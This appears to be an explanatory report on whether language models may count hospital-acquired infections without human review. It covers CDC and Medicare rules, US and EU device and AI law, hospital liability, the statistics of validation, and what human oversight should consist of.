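In the US, CDC requires an infection preventionist to make the final determination, so a hospital that used a model alone to determine its official CLABSI, CAUTI or surgical infection cases would violate its reporting terms. No device or AI law in the US or the European Union appears to forbid this. Whether those laws apply depends mostly on whether the software influences a patient's care, and counting past infections usually doesn't. The hospital is responsible for any wrong count it reports, even if software caused the error.

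### CDC's rule on who decides

Under the overview chapter of CDC's *National Healthcare Safety Network (NHSN) Patient Safety Component Manual* (2025), infection preventionists (IPs) and their designees look for infections by screening laboratory results, pharmacy data, scans and notes. Hospitals may train other people to screen these sources, "but the IP must make the final determination". For January 2026, CDC lists only one change to that chapter, some added information about two new parts of the network, so the rule should still stand. CDC's earlier manual (2011) already required "the person performing surveillance" to decide that a case met the criteria before anyone reported it.

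The chapter doesn't mention AI, and CDC doesn't appear to have published a position on language models in surveillance. Applying the rule to the five arrangements described earlier therefore takes some interpretation.

| Arrangement | Does it comply for official counts? |
|---|---|
| Model summarises the chart, a person decides | Yes, if the person is a preventionist |
| Model drafts a determination, a person confirms every one | Yes, on the same condition |
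| Model screens, people review only its positives | Unclear |
| Model decides, people review uncertain cases and a sample | No, because the model makes most determinations |
| Model decides and reports, with no review | No |

Positives-only review, in which preventionists check only the cases a model flags, is difficult to classify, which matters because several researchers favour it. It could count as screening, since hospitals already let software select the charts that preventionists read. But a language model that dismisses a patient's flank pain as muscular has applied the surveillance definition itself, which looks much more like a determination than filtering out negative urine cultures does. CDC would have to decide whether positives-only review is screening or determination.

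The rule also doesn't specify how carefully a preventionist must review each case. Someone who approves 50 drafts in ten minutes seems to comply as fully as someone who reads 50 charts. So the rule puts a qualified person in charge of each determination but does little to prevent automation bias.

The manual, which is not a statute, binds hospitals through the agreement they accept in order to use NHSN. In its 2008 participation terms, CDC told hospitals to follow the protocols "exactly as described", including the surveillance method. An updated agreement took effect on 21 May 2026. If a hospital's administrator has not accepted it by 1 June 2027, the hospital cannot report data until someone does, according to CDC's *Guidance for Accepting the Updated NHSN Agreement to Participate and Consent* (2026).

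In an email to users, CDC (2026) listed the main changes in the new version. CDC will share data with the federal office for emergency preparedness, hospitals will be able to report claims data, and patient-level data will get stronger protection. None of the listed changes concerns AI or who makes determinations.

CDC can suspend or end a user's access for serious breaches of its separate "Rules of Behavior", which are mainly about security. Losing the ability to report would be expensive for a hospital, because Medicare requires the data.

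A hospital commits to following the protocol only for "in-plan" surveillance, which covers the infections listed in its monthly reporting plan. It can also track infections "off-plan" for its own use without committing to the protocol, and CDC leaves those data out of its publications. A hospital could therefore let a model count off-plan infections, such as heart device infections or pneumonia in patients who were never on a ventilator, without a preventionist reading any of the charts.

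CDC allows some automation in surveillance. It accepts validated electronic counts of device days, though the chapter has no equivalent validation test for infection determinations. For hospital-onset bacteraemia, CDC uses its own software to determine which cases count. CDC's *Spring 2026 NHSN Vendor Webinar* (2026) lists digital measures in development, but CLABSI, CAUTI and surgical site infection are not among them. The preventionist rule will probably continue to apply to those infections for some time unless CDC rewrites it.

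### The staff a hospital must have

Hospitals that treat Medicare patients must also meet federal regulations called conditions of participation. Infection Control Today's *How Infection Prevention and Control Uses Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these still require qualified infection preventionists. The relevant part, 42 CFR 482.42(c)(2), as quoted in training slides from Methodist College, makes preventionists responsible for developing and carrying out hospital-wide surveillance policies that follow nationally recognised guidelines.

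A hospital therefore cannot replace its last preventionist with a model. But the Medicare condition assigns responsibility for policies, not for each chart, and it sets no minimum number of staff per bed. If CDC dropped its rule, a hospital could probably meet the condition with one preventionist who wrote and supervised a procedure under which a model made every determination. The hospital still could not leave that procedure to its IT department or a software company.

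### Who answers for a wrong count

The hospital is the party to the agreement to participate in CDC's National Healthcare Safety Network (NHSN). CDC's *FAQs About NHSN Agreement to Participate and Consent*, written for the 2018 version, explains that an administrator accepts the agreement after informing an executive of its terms. CDC may give patient-level data to Medicare to validate a hospital's reports or hear its appeals, but it will not give any organisation the name of a preventionist. For 2025 data, Oregon's *HAI Internal Validation Guidance* asks each hospital to check every row of its own data against what it reported and against sources such as operative reports.

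None of these documents assigns any responsibility to a software company. A hospital might recover its losses from a vendor if their contract allows it, but it could not answer a Medicare audit by blaming the vendor's model.

CDC and CMS warned in 2015 that hospitals that knowingly submit false infection data may be breaking Medicare law. Under the federal False Claims Act, which covers false claims for government money, "knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. Lawyers might dispute whether an infection count is close enough to a claim for payment for the Act to apply, and courts do not appear to have ruled on a count made by a language model. Still, the definition gives a rough idea of the risk. A hospital that tested its model, corrected the faults it found and still made some honest errors would have a good defence, but a hospital would not if it kept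 using a model after a test showed it missed a third of infections, because the low count suited it.

Positives-only review falls somewhere between these. If a hospital's own validation puts its model's sensitivity at 90%, its managers know that the published count is probably about 10% too low, and that this makes the hospital look better. They could reply that preventionists also miss infections, and that state auditors have long treated such misses as errors to correct, not as fraud. That defence seems reasonable if the hospital has disclosed the method and can show that its earlier, manual counts were no better. It would be weaker if the hospital had chosen the model's threshold to keep the count down.

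### When the software is a medical device in the US

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, but Congress excluded several kinds in 2016. One is software for the "administrative support of a health care facility". The statute's examples, reproduced in FDA's *Report on Risks and Benefits to Health of Non-Device Software Functions* (2024), include billing, business analytics, information about patient populations and population health management. FDA's *Step 2*, part of an online guide for software developers, classes such software as "likely not a device".

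Counting last month's CLABSIs fits this description well. This is an inference, because FDA does not name infection surveillance among its examples, but the structure of the statute supports it. The exclusions for electronic patient records and laboratory data do not apply if the software interprets the data for certain purposes. The administrative exclusion has no such limit, so a model could interpret clinical notes and still fall within it.

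An alert that affects a patient's care is another matter. It escapes device regulation only if it meets the conditions for clinical decision support, which FDA interprets in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The software must meet all four:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from devices.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or test results.
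3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

A model that reads a patient's notes for signs of an infected line is probably not a device if the hospital uses its findings only in next month's count. If the model puts the patient on a list for a nurse to discuss with the ward that week, and shows the evidence, it may qualify as decision support. If it pages a doctor at night to warn of sepsis, it is a device. The FDA gives almost exactly that example, because a doctor responding to an urgent alarm has little time to check the reasoning.

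Under these conditions, a model may read a radiologist's report but not the scan itself. Routine temperatures are usually acceptable, but software that analyses hourly heart rate and oxygen readings to detect deterioration is a device. The recipient must also be licensed, registered or certified to administer health care. Some preventionists come from public health and hold no clinical licence, so a recommendation sent only to them might not qualify.

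The guidance is advice on how FDA interprets the law, and companies may meet the fourth condition in other ways. FDA recommends that the software list the data it needs, describe how its developers validated it, and flag any missing or corrupted data for a particular patient. A hospital could sensibly want the same features in a counting tool that FDA doesn't regulate, since missing facts caused most of the disagreements in the Stanford CLABSI trial.

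US device law thus encourages human review where software influences treatment, because a tool that leaves the decision to a professional can avoid regulation. It gives a hospital no similar reason to review a retrospective count of infections. If one product does both jobs, FDA assesses the part that is a device.

### Privacy duties

Privacy law applies whether or not anyone reviews the model's answers. The US health privacy rules, known as HIPAA, allow a hospital to use patients' records to assess the quality of its care and to report to public health authorities without asking each patient. If an outside company processes identifiable records for the hospital, the two need a contract that limits what the company may do with those records.

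HIPAA also requires hospitals to use no more information than a task needs, and to use a whole medical record only when they can specifically justify it. This limit could reduce accuracy, because models make more mistakes when the deciding note is missing. A hospital can probably justify broad access because preventionists already search the full chart. Sending every patient's record would be harder to justify when only patients with a positive culture are candidates.

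CDC's assurance of confidentiality under Section 308(d) of the Public Health Service Act prevents the agency from disclosing identifiable data beyond the purposes in the agreement without consent. The assurance covers what hospitals submit to NHSN, but not the copies of notes that a hospital sends to a software company.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation comes closer to restricting autonomy. With some exceptions, Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An infection count changes the hospital's figures but not the patient's treatment or rights, so the article should not normally apply. It might apply if the hospital also used the finding that a patient had an infection to decide, say, who paid for a longer stay.

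### The European Union's device and AI laws

Whether EU device law applies also depends on what the software is for. In a proposal to revise that law, the European Commission (2025) includes software among the things that can be a medical device. Official EU guidance requires the software to do something for the benefit of individual patients, and excludes software intended only for epidemiological studies or registers. The law therefore probably covers a tool that warns a doctor about a particular patient, but not one that only counts infections.

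The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it serves a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, which White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) summarises as areas such as employment, law enforcement and access to essential services. Counting infections doesn't fit any of these purposes. A system can also be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs approval from an independent body. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually needs such approval as a medical device, so a clinical infection alert would normally be high-risk.

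(The Act is not aimed at software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. A program like the Swiss CLABSI algorithm, if an EU hospital ran it, would probably not count as AI at all.)

The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force on 27 July and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices. As of December 2026, they do not yet apply to any infection software.

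The amendment also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". According to law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026), software used only for efficiency or convenience no longer qualifies unless its failure would endanger health. However, Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports Commission guidance that a system can be high-risk because of how it could realistically fail, whatever its stated purpose.

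Article 14 requires developers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. A separate article requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

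None of this requires a person to approve every output. The Act does have such a rule for remote biometric identification, where at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Since Article 14 has no similar rule for medical software, a hospital could probably comply by monitoring a system closely and intervening when necessary. Oversight has to suit the risk and the system's autonomy, so an urgent sepsis alert would need more oversight than a weekly list would.

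These duties may change before 2028. Lawmakers added a provision that lets the Commission limit several of them, including those in Article 14, if device law already gives equal or better protection. The text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* gives the Commission until 2 August 2027 to adopt the details, although Orrick puts the deadline a year later. The Commission's proposal on device law would also amend the list linking medical devices to the AI Act.

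Hospitals in the EU that use AI must already take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who operate it, even if the software is a simple counting tool that is neither a medical device nor high-risk. They should therefore teach their preventionists how their model tends to fail. According to White & Case, the amendment softened the duty from ensuring a sufficient level of literacy to taking measures to support it.

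The table compares the three uses of the same model. Its classifications are inferences from the general rules, because the FDA and EU texts cited here do not mention infection surveillance.

| Use | US device law | EU device law and AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Counts last month's infections | Probably not a device | Probably not a device, and not high-risk |
| Lists patients for a nurse to discuss that week, with evidence | May be exempt as decision support | Probably a device, and high-risk if it needs independent approval |
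| Sends an urgent sepsis warning | A device | A device, and normally high-risk from August 2028 |

US and EU law differ on the middle row. In the US, a tool can avoid device regulation if it shows a professional the basis for its output. EU device law has no such exemption, so the same list could need independent approval there.

### What professional bodies advise

Professional bodies mostly support AI as an aid to preventionists, and their statements do not bind hospitals. In 2025, the two main US societies in the field, the Society for Healthcare Epidemiology of America (SHEA) and APIC, published a joint position paper with two infectious disease societies on the resources that infection prevention programmes need. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence in Infection Prevention and Control* (Hei, 2026) cites it as recommending the use of AI to educate, train and test clinical staff. This role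 is much more limited than making determinations, but it could be useful because many preventionists failed the annual test described earlier at the first attempt.

APIC's press release *Study Shows Potential for Using AI Tools to Detect HAIs* (2024) was more enthusiastic, presenting an early study as evidence that AI could become part of routine surveillance. However, the release promoted one paper in APIC's own journal and was not a formal position on who should decide.

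Hei, a senior preventionist at the patient-safety organisation ECRI, concludes that AI should complement human judgement. She notes that ECRI ranked the misuse of chatbots first among its health hazards for 2026. Infection Control Today describes the tools as decision support, not autonomous decision makers. Both articles rely on studies of older models, so their caution about accuracy may not apply to current ones, but their concerns about missing data and tools tested at a single hospital would still apply.

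Accreditors and international bodies have so far given broader advice. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published voluntary guidance on AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group. It recommends that hospitals set up formal oversight of their AI tools, protect patients' data, monitor how the tools perform locally, report safety problems and train staff. These measures would make sense for a surveillance model whether or not a person reviewed each case.

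In its 2021 ethics guidance, the World Health Organization says that people should remain in control of health-care systems and medical decisions. In its 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, which include models that can read charts, it warns about automation bias. The principle of human control clearly covers an alert that could change a patient's treatment, but its requirements for a monthly count are less clear. A hospital might keep control of the count by auditing the model and being able to switch it off. In the US, that would not be enough for an official CLABSI count, because CDC still requires the preventionist's determination.

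## What validation would an autonomous system need to pass?

Before a system counts infections without review, someone should lock its exact version, test it on past cases, run it silently on current patients, repeat the test in other hospitals, and then release it for one type of infection at a time. Each step can expose faults that the earlier ones cannot. No language model appears to have completed these steps, and there is no agreed pass mark. Van der Werff and colleagues found no clear cut-offs for when an algorithm is accurate enough. Wu and colleagues argue that individual health systems should not have to set the standard for a measure used to compare them. They want the National Healthcare Safety Network (NHSN) to define the tests, and they say direct reporting to CDC would require federal guidance on accuracy.

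### Fixing the version

A test result applies only to the combination of model, prompt, settings and data that produced it. When Alzyood and colleagues changed only the prompt, GPT-5.1's accuracy ranged from 78.6% to 95.7%.

*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) suggests testing a version of the model that is locked against changes. Each case can go to the model as a separate request, so that earlier patients don't influence the answer, and the settings that control randomness should stay the same throughout. Because the same chart can still produce different answers, the primer also suggests running each case more than once. An official infection count would also need a rule for which run is final, because otherwise staff could rerun a doubtful case until the model called it negative.

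The list of documents the model receives must also be fixed. Wu and colleagues warn that the way a system selects its input could encourage hospitals to manipulate their data. For example, if a hospital stopped supplying nursing notes, the model would miss some of the symptoms needed to count a urinary infection, and the hospital's reported rate would fall.

CDC's *2025 NHSN Patient Safety External Validation Toolkit* (2026) instructs state auditors to apply the rules for the year the data come from. A model applied to 2025 patient data therefore needs the definitions in the 2025 manual.

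Researchers can record most of these details with TRIPOD-LLM, a reporting checklist for studies of language models. *AI-Assisted Hypothesis Generation for Hospital Quality Improvement* (2026) includes a completed copy, which lists where readers can find the model's name and version, the data and how the researchers divided them, and the model's tasks, inputs and outputs. The checklist would help in infection surveillance, where some published abstracts don't name the model. It makes a study easier to judge but doesn't measure how well the system performs, so researchers could fill in every item for a system that missed half of all infections.

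### Testing on past cases

The next step is to run the locked system on every candidate case from a continuous period, ideally a year or more, so that ambiguous cases appear in their natural proportion. The Stanford CLABSI trial had 40 cases from five months, half of them infections, and Wu and colleagues think it probably under-represented rare situations. In the VA study of heart devices, Basnet and colleagues also tested equal numbers of infected and uninfected patients. GPT-4o correctly ruled out all 50 uninfected cases, but that result is compatible with a true specificity of 93%, which would mean about 64 false positives among 900 non-infections.

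The researchers must also keep the preventionists' determinations out of the model's input. A model that could read the form where preventionists record their findings might copy the determination, and its accuracy would collapse once nobody filled in the form. For the same reason, the researchers should develop the prompt on one set of charts and test it on another.

### Who decides what is correct

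Hospitals' existing determinations are a convenient reference standard, but they contain errors, and other sources can be worse. *Automated surveillance of non-ventilator-associated hospital-acquired pneumonia (nvHAP)* reviewed 23 systems, 14 of which had been validated. Some of those validations used discharge codes or the treating doctor's diagnosis as the standard, and neither establishes whether a case meets a surveillance definition.

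One common remedy is to have experts re-examine the cases on which the system and the hospital disagree. When Nordman and colleagues did this at Barnes-Jewish, the system's measured sensitivity rose from 90% to 93%. Correcting the preventionists' errors was worthwhile, but such a review can only improve the system's score. Every disagreement initially counts as a system error, and the experts either confirm the error or remove it. They don't review cases where the system and the preventionist made the same mistake.

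At Barnes-Jewish, the system and the preventionist agreed on 849 charts, including 587 that both called negative. If 2% of those 587 were infections, the system would have missed about 12 more, and its sensitivity would be 90% instead of 93%. If 5% were, its sensitivity would be about 85%. Shared mistakes are plausible, since both may rely on the same incomplete notes.

The experts therefore need to judge a random sample that includes cases of agreement. Even if they had read 150 of the 587 charts and found no infections, the other 437 could still have included as many as ten (at one-sided 95% confidence).

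Sampling also affects the arithmetic. Suppose a system calls 300 of 1,000 candidates positive and 700 negative, and experts read 100 charts from each group. They find 95 infections among the positives and 3 among the negatives. It is tempting to say that the system found 95 of 98 infections, or 97%. But each positive chart in the sample stands for three charts and each negative chart for seven:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{95 \times 3}{95 \times 3 + 3 \times 7} = \frac{285}{306} = 93\%$$

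The uncertainty is much larger than the correction. Three infections in 100 negatives are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5%, so the system's sensitivity could be as low as 83% or as high as 98%, even before allowing for uncertainty about the positives. Most of the experts' time should therefore go to the negatives, where each chart is less likely to contain anything of interest. (The Swiss validation of a fully automated algorithm had a related problem, because the researchers added extra positives to their random sample.)

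Some validations review only the cases that the system flagged. For CLABSI, *Surveillance of catheter-associated bloodstream infections* had specialists review every episode that a fully automated algorithm had identified over two years. That design can measure how many of the reported infections are real, but not how many the algorithm missed. *A surveillance method to identify patients with sepsis from electronic health records* describes a stronger design from Hong Kong. A computer randomly chose 245 patients that the method had classified as having sepsis and 245 that it had classified as having an uncomplicated infection. Two clinicians who didn't know the classifications read the records and settled their differences by discussion.

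The rest of the validation could follow CDC's audit method. The auditors download and "freeze" a hospital's reported data before they choose any charts. They mix reported and unreported cases and judge them all before learning which ones the hospital reported. If they and the hospital can't agree, CDC decides. In a test of a language model, the experts would also have to judge the cases without seeing the model's explanation.

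Two further details of CDC's method would expose missing data. The list of positive cultures should generally come directly from the laboratory's system rather than a vendor's software, so it would include patients the software never flagged. CDC also discourages auditors from using copied records, which can be incomplete. If experts read only the notes that the model received, they would miss the same infections as the model and score it as correct.

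### How many infections a test needs

Stanford's surgical tool found all 146 known infections, but a tool with a true sensitivity of 97.5% would have about a 2.5% chance of finding them all, since $0.975^{146} \approx 0.025$. So 97.5% is the lower end of the usual two-sided 95% confidence interval for the tool's sensitivity.

To show that sensitivity is at least 99%, the test needs enough infections that a system at exactly 99% would probably miss at least one. With no misses and one-sided 95% confidence, the requirement is

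$$0.99^{n} \le 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n = 299$$

The number rises quickly if the system makes any mistakes.

| Infections missed in the test | Needed to show at least 90% sensitivity | At least 95% | At least 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

A test with 299 infections and no misses allowed would also fail many good systems. A system that truly finds 99.5% of infections would pass only about 22% of the time. Anyone who wants to prove that a system finds at least 99% of infections should therefore plan to include several hundred more and decide in advance how many misses to accept.

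An average US hospital, with three or four CLABSIs a year, would need about 85 years to collect 299. Even Barnes-Jewish, with 1,260 beds, took three and a half years to collect 291 confirmed urinary infections. The model, the notes and the definitions would all change while a single hospital collected its cases, so hospitals have to pool them.

The experts also have to read many more charts than there are infections. If one candidate in five is a real infection, they would need to read about 1,500 charts to find 299, which would take roughly 620 hours at 25 minutes per chart. In the Virginia audit, only 15 of 320 positive blood cultures were CLABSIs. At that rate, the experts would need to read about 6,400 charts over about 2,700 hours. This is a lot of work but not unheard of. *Accuracy of using automated methods for detecting adverse events*, a research protocol for older software, describes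 a plan to review 639 charts with pneumonia, catheter infections or falls and 3,099 without them at one hospital. The plan also included a further test at a second hospital.

Existing audits could supply some of the cases. CDC recommends reviewing up to 40 charts for each infection type in each hospital, and auditing about 30 hospitals in a larger state. That gives up to about 1,200 charts for each infection type. If a quarter of them showed real infections, the audit would supply 300, but in many audits the share is much lower.

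Medicare's audit is larger. CMS checks up to 400 hospitals a year and assigns each to one of two infection groups, according to Feilmeier's *Overview of FY 2027 Inpatient Data Validation Efforts for Hospitals Selected Randomly* (2024). It normally checks up to four CLABSI candidates per quarter at each hospital in the CLABSI and CAUTI group. With half the hospitals in each group, that is up to about 3,200 CLABSI candidates a year. CMS's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2029 Inpatient Hospitals Selected Randomly for Validation* (2026) confirms that the checks continue for 2026 data.

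Sixteen candidates from one hospital provide very little evidence of a model's accuracy. If four were real infections, a model with 90% sensitivity would still find all four about two times in three. But if half of the hospitals used the same model and one candidate in five were real, the combined audit would include about 320 infections. CMS would have to record which system each hospital used. It would also have to analyse up to 200 of the hospitals separately, because it selects them for reasons such as past failures or unusual data.

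A pooled test measures average performance, so it can hide poor performance at a single hospital. Even if the model detects every infection in the pooled sample, its true sensitivity at a hospital that contributed ten of them could still be 69%. Each hospital therefore needs its own check for gross faults, such as a missing feed of catheter dates, even after the pooled test has shown how well the model reads charts.

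### Running silently

In a silent run, the system processes new patients' records as they come in. Preventionists make their determinations as usual without seeing the system's answers, and researchers later compare the two. McKinney and colleagues describe evidence frameworks that place this kind of trial between retrospective tests and randomised trials.

A silent run exposes faults that tests on old records miss, because by the time researchers extract last year's charts, the late notes have arrived, the laboratory has corrected its reports, and someone has entered the missing dates. A live system might read the chart two days before the note that mentions flank pain arrives. The hospital should therefore store each answer at the moment it would have entered the official count, and not rerun the system once the chart is complete.

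A three-month run at an average hospital would include about one CLABSI, too few to estimate sensitivity reliably. But within weeks it could show how often the system received an incomplete chart, failed to run or included a patient from the wrong ward. The hospital could also use the run to work out how long to wait before making a determination.

*ChatEHR automation supports enhanced surveillance of surgical site infections* (Tsering, 2026) announced a different approach at Stanford, a pilot in which the model reads clinical notes and quality specialists review the patients it flags. The pilot will show how many flags are wrong in daily use. It can reveal missed infections only if the hospital keeps looking for them by another method. The specialists cannot serve as an independent standard because they see the model's answers.

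### Moving to other hospitals

A system that performs well at one hospital often fails to do so at others. Van der Werff and colleagues cite one evaluation in which a sepsis prediction model from Epic, a company that sells electronic record systems, identified only 33% of patients with sepsis. In another, across nine US hospitals, the model's ability to rank patients by risk ranged from 0.55 to 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

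Simpler software has the same problem. A scoring system for surgical infections, tested on 13,723 operations in the Netherlands, France and Spain, had a sensitivity between 67% and 100% for heart surgery. The share of flagged heart surgery patients who had an infection ranged from 8% to 35%. Another study that van der Werff and colleagues cite found that differences in how often hospitals take cultures affected this kind of algorithm.

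A language model should cope better with unfamiliar wording than software that depends on codes or set phrases, but it has no such advantage when a hospital keeps catheter records in a separate program or scans outside laboratory results as images. The test hospitals should therefore differ in their record systems, size, patients and culturing habits. Testing at five hospitals that share one record system and one set of note templates would increase the number of infections in the study but expose few new faults.

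### The same model, different counts

A model can be equally accurate at every hospital and still distort comparisons between them. Suppose the model from the earlier example, with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, is used at hospitals that each have 1,000 candidate cases and exactly as many infections as the national model predicts. Each hospital's standardized infection ratio should then be 1.0.

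| Real infections among 1,000 candidates | Found | False positives | Reported | Ratio without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 475 | 0.95 |
| 300 | 270 | 35 | 305 | 1.02 |
| 200 | 180 | 40 | 220 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 135 | 1.35 |

If $p$ is the share of candidates who really have an infection, the distortion is

$$\frac{\text{reported}}{\text{true}} = \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times \frac{1-p}{p}$$

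This model's errors cancel out only when exactly a third of the candidates are real. If fewer are real, the hospital looks worse than it is, and if more are real, it looks better.

The share of candidates who have infections depends partly on how often staff take cultures. Suppose two hospitals each have 100 infections, but one has 500 candidates and the other has 1,000 because its doctors order more cultures. A model that detects 90% of infections and wrongly flags 5% of the other candidates would report 110 infections at the first hospital and 135 at the second. The second would appear to have 23% more infections because it tested more patients.

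These differences matter for payment because CMS's *Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program* penalises hospitals by rank. An error that raised every hospital's count by 10% would not change the ranking, but one that raised some counts by 2% and others by 35% would.

A statistician could correct the counts afterwards. In the last row, subtracting 5% of all candidates from the reported number and dividing by 0.85 (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) gives $(135 - 50)/0.85 = 100$. But if the specificity at that hospital were 93% rather than 95%, the model would report 153 infections, and the same correction would give 121. The correction works only if someone has measured the error rates locally, which again requires reading charts.

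### What counts as good enough

Perfection is the simplest standard, but no finite test can prove it, and hospitals' own reports seldom reach it.

Medicare's audit of hospitals is more lenient than its 75% pass mark suggests. CMS calculates a confidence interval for the rate of agreement, and the hospital passes if the upper end is at least 75%. With 40 cases and a simple 95% interval, agreement on 24 of them (60%) would be enough. This leniency is reasonable because a hospital could otherwise be penalised for bad luck in a small sample. A new system should pass only if the lower end of the interval meets the required rate, because its developers are asking to remove a safeguard and can collect more cases if the result is uncertain.

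Many people would accept a model that does at least as well as current reviewers. To test this fairly, independent experts would judge the same cases without knowing what either the model or the preventionist had answered. Even with the same number of errors, though, the model could report a very different number of infections. Suppose 200 of 1,000 candidates are infections. Preventionists with a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 98.5%, close to the pooled CLABSI audit results, would make 46 errors and report 178 infections. A model with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 95.5% would also make 46 errors but report 226. If hospitals switched one at a time, each hospital's infections would appear to rise by 27% in the month it switched. CDC would need to set separate limits for missed infections and false positives, or switch every hospital at once and recalculate the predicted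 numbers.

The most relevant standard for public comparisons is that automation should not change how hospitals compare with one another. *Clostridioides difficile surveillance* provides a method for testing this, having compared automated with conventional surveillance in 16 hospitals over nine years. The researchers calculated each hospital's rate by both methods, looked for hospitals where the gap was unusually large, and ranked the hospitals by rate. They also checked whether the two methods showed the same trend over time. The long period matters because a single hospital's annual count is usually too small to reveal a modest bias.

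A sensible rule for official counts might require that the system miss no more infections than human reviewers do, and that no hospital's count differ from the expert count by more than, for instance, 5%. The 5% limit is demanding. In a hospital where only 100 of 1,000 candidate cases are real infections, a model with 95% sensitivity could make no more than ten false positives, which requires a specificity of about 98.9%.

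The system at Barnes-Jewish comes close to passing. On the experts' corrected figures, it reported 303 infections when there were 315, about 4% too few, which would pass. With the same error rates, it would fail at the hospital with 100 infections, where it would report about 107, or 7% too many. Its true error rates are probably higher than the corrected ones. Internal surveillance doesn't need a test this strict, because a hospital only needs to know that the error rate is stable enough to show a real trend.

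### Checks by patient group

An overall figure can also hide poor results for some patients. McKinney and colleagues recommend deciding in advance to report results by age group, sex, race and ethnicity. Validation for infection surveillance also needs to report results by clinical group, because children's charts differ from adults' and patients with leukaemia are more likely to fall under the mucosal barrier exclusion. GPT-5.1 got this exclusion wrong with every prompt in the invented cases.

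Small numbers again make results for subgroups uncertain. If a test includes 30 infections in children and the model finds all of them, its true sensitivity in children could still be as low as 88%. Pooled tests therefore need extra cases from the smaller groups, weighted so that they don't distort the overall result.

Accuracy tests would miss some inequalities. If nurses ask fewer questions of patients who need an interpreter, fewer of those patients will have pain on record. Under the rules, the model and the experts would both correctly classify patients with no recorded symptoms as not meeting the definition. To find the problem, a hospital could compare how often patients in each group have a positive urine culture but no recorded symptoms.

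### Releasing it, and testing again

A system that passes for one infection should be released for that infection only, because each infection has its own definition and data gaps. Ventilator-associated events, a group of complications in patients on breathing machines, would be a good first choice. Wu and colleagues note that software can already determine them almost entirely from structured data, and only lung tissue reports have to be read. CAUTI could follow, and CLABSI should come later because it has many exclusions. While CDC requires a preventionist to make the final determination, hospitals can try such a release only on infections they track for their own use.

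During the first months of release, blinded reviewers should keep checking a random sample. DiBiase and colleagues checked 16 randomly chosen blood cultures from each quarter at UNC Hospitals, which shows that a small programme is practical. A sample of that size would include at least one error 81% of the time if the system were wrong in 10% of cases, but only 28% of the time if it were wrong in 2%. It can therefore catch a serious failure, but detecting a gradual decline would take results from many hospitals.

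Van der Werff and colleagues use the term "performance drift" for the loss of accuracy that occurs when the data a system receives no longer resemble the data its developers used. They recommend regular appraisal, and several events should prompt an immediate retest:

- a new version of the model, or any change to the prompt or settings
- new note templates, or the arrival of software that drafts notes
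- a change in laboratory methods or in how often staff take cultures
- a new group of patients, such as those of a transplant unit
- CDC's revised definitions each January

A new model version is the easiest change to test. Wu and colleagues warn that updates can make a model worse unpredictably. A group of hospitals could keep a bank of cases that experts have already judged, hidden from developers, and run the old and new versions on all of them. Suppose the new version changes 30 answers out of 1,000, of which 22 become right and 8 become wrong. This improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. But if the 22 corrections all removed false positives and the 8 new errors were all missed infections, the count would fall by 30 with no change in actual infections. Hospitals should therefore run both versions for an overlapping period and publish both counts, so that readers can see how much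 of the trend comes from the software.

The January revisions require more work, because experts have to judge the affected cases in the bank again under the new rules. The answers for most cases in the bank will stay the same. In 2026, for instance, the longer window for bone infections would have mattered only for patients with a possible bone infection.

A bank of old cases can't show how a model performs after the style of the notes changes. If a hospital introduces note-drafting software in March, every chart in the bank will still have the old style, so the model's score on the bank will stay the same. To measure the software's effect on the model's accuracy, the hospital needs experts to judge a random sample of charts written after March.

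## What should human oversight consist of?

For official counts, a preventionist should decide every case the hospital reports, and someone should regularly read a random sample of the cases the model ruled out. CDC already requires a preventionist to make the final determination, but its rule does not specify what that person should see, who may change the result or how often anyone should review the ruled-out cases.

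### What researchers propose

Alzyood and colleagues propose that a model select the cases for review and that preventionists make the final decision. Their main reason is that GPT-5.1's errors were nearly all false positives, so an unmonitored model could inflate a hospital's infection rate. They also cite a 2026 viewpoint by Morgan and others to argue that reasonable people could classify some borderline cases either way. This is a weak reason for human review, because a preventionist's answer on such a case is no more correct than the model's. Human review does at least give the hospital someone who can explain the choice to an auditor.

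Nordman and colleagues expect people to do less chart reading and more final quality checking. They keep a person in the process because records are incomplete, notes are ambiguous and some decisions need context. They don't define the quality check, but they estimate the time saved by assuming that people read only the 303 positives. Basnet and colleagues similarly suggest a structured review by the model followed by a brief one by an expert. They add that the model can also check the person, since in earlier work up to 37% of cases needed corrections after a single reviewer had read them.

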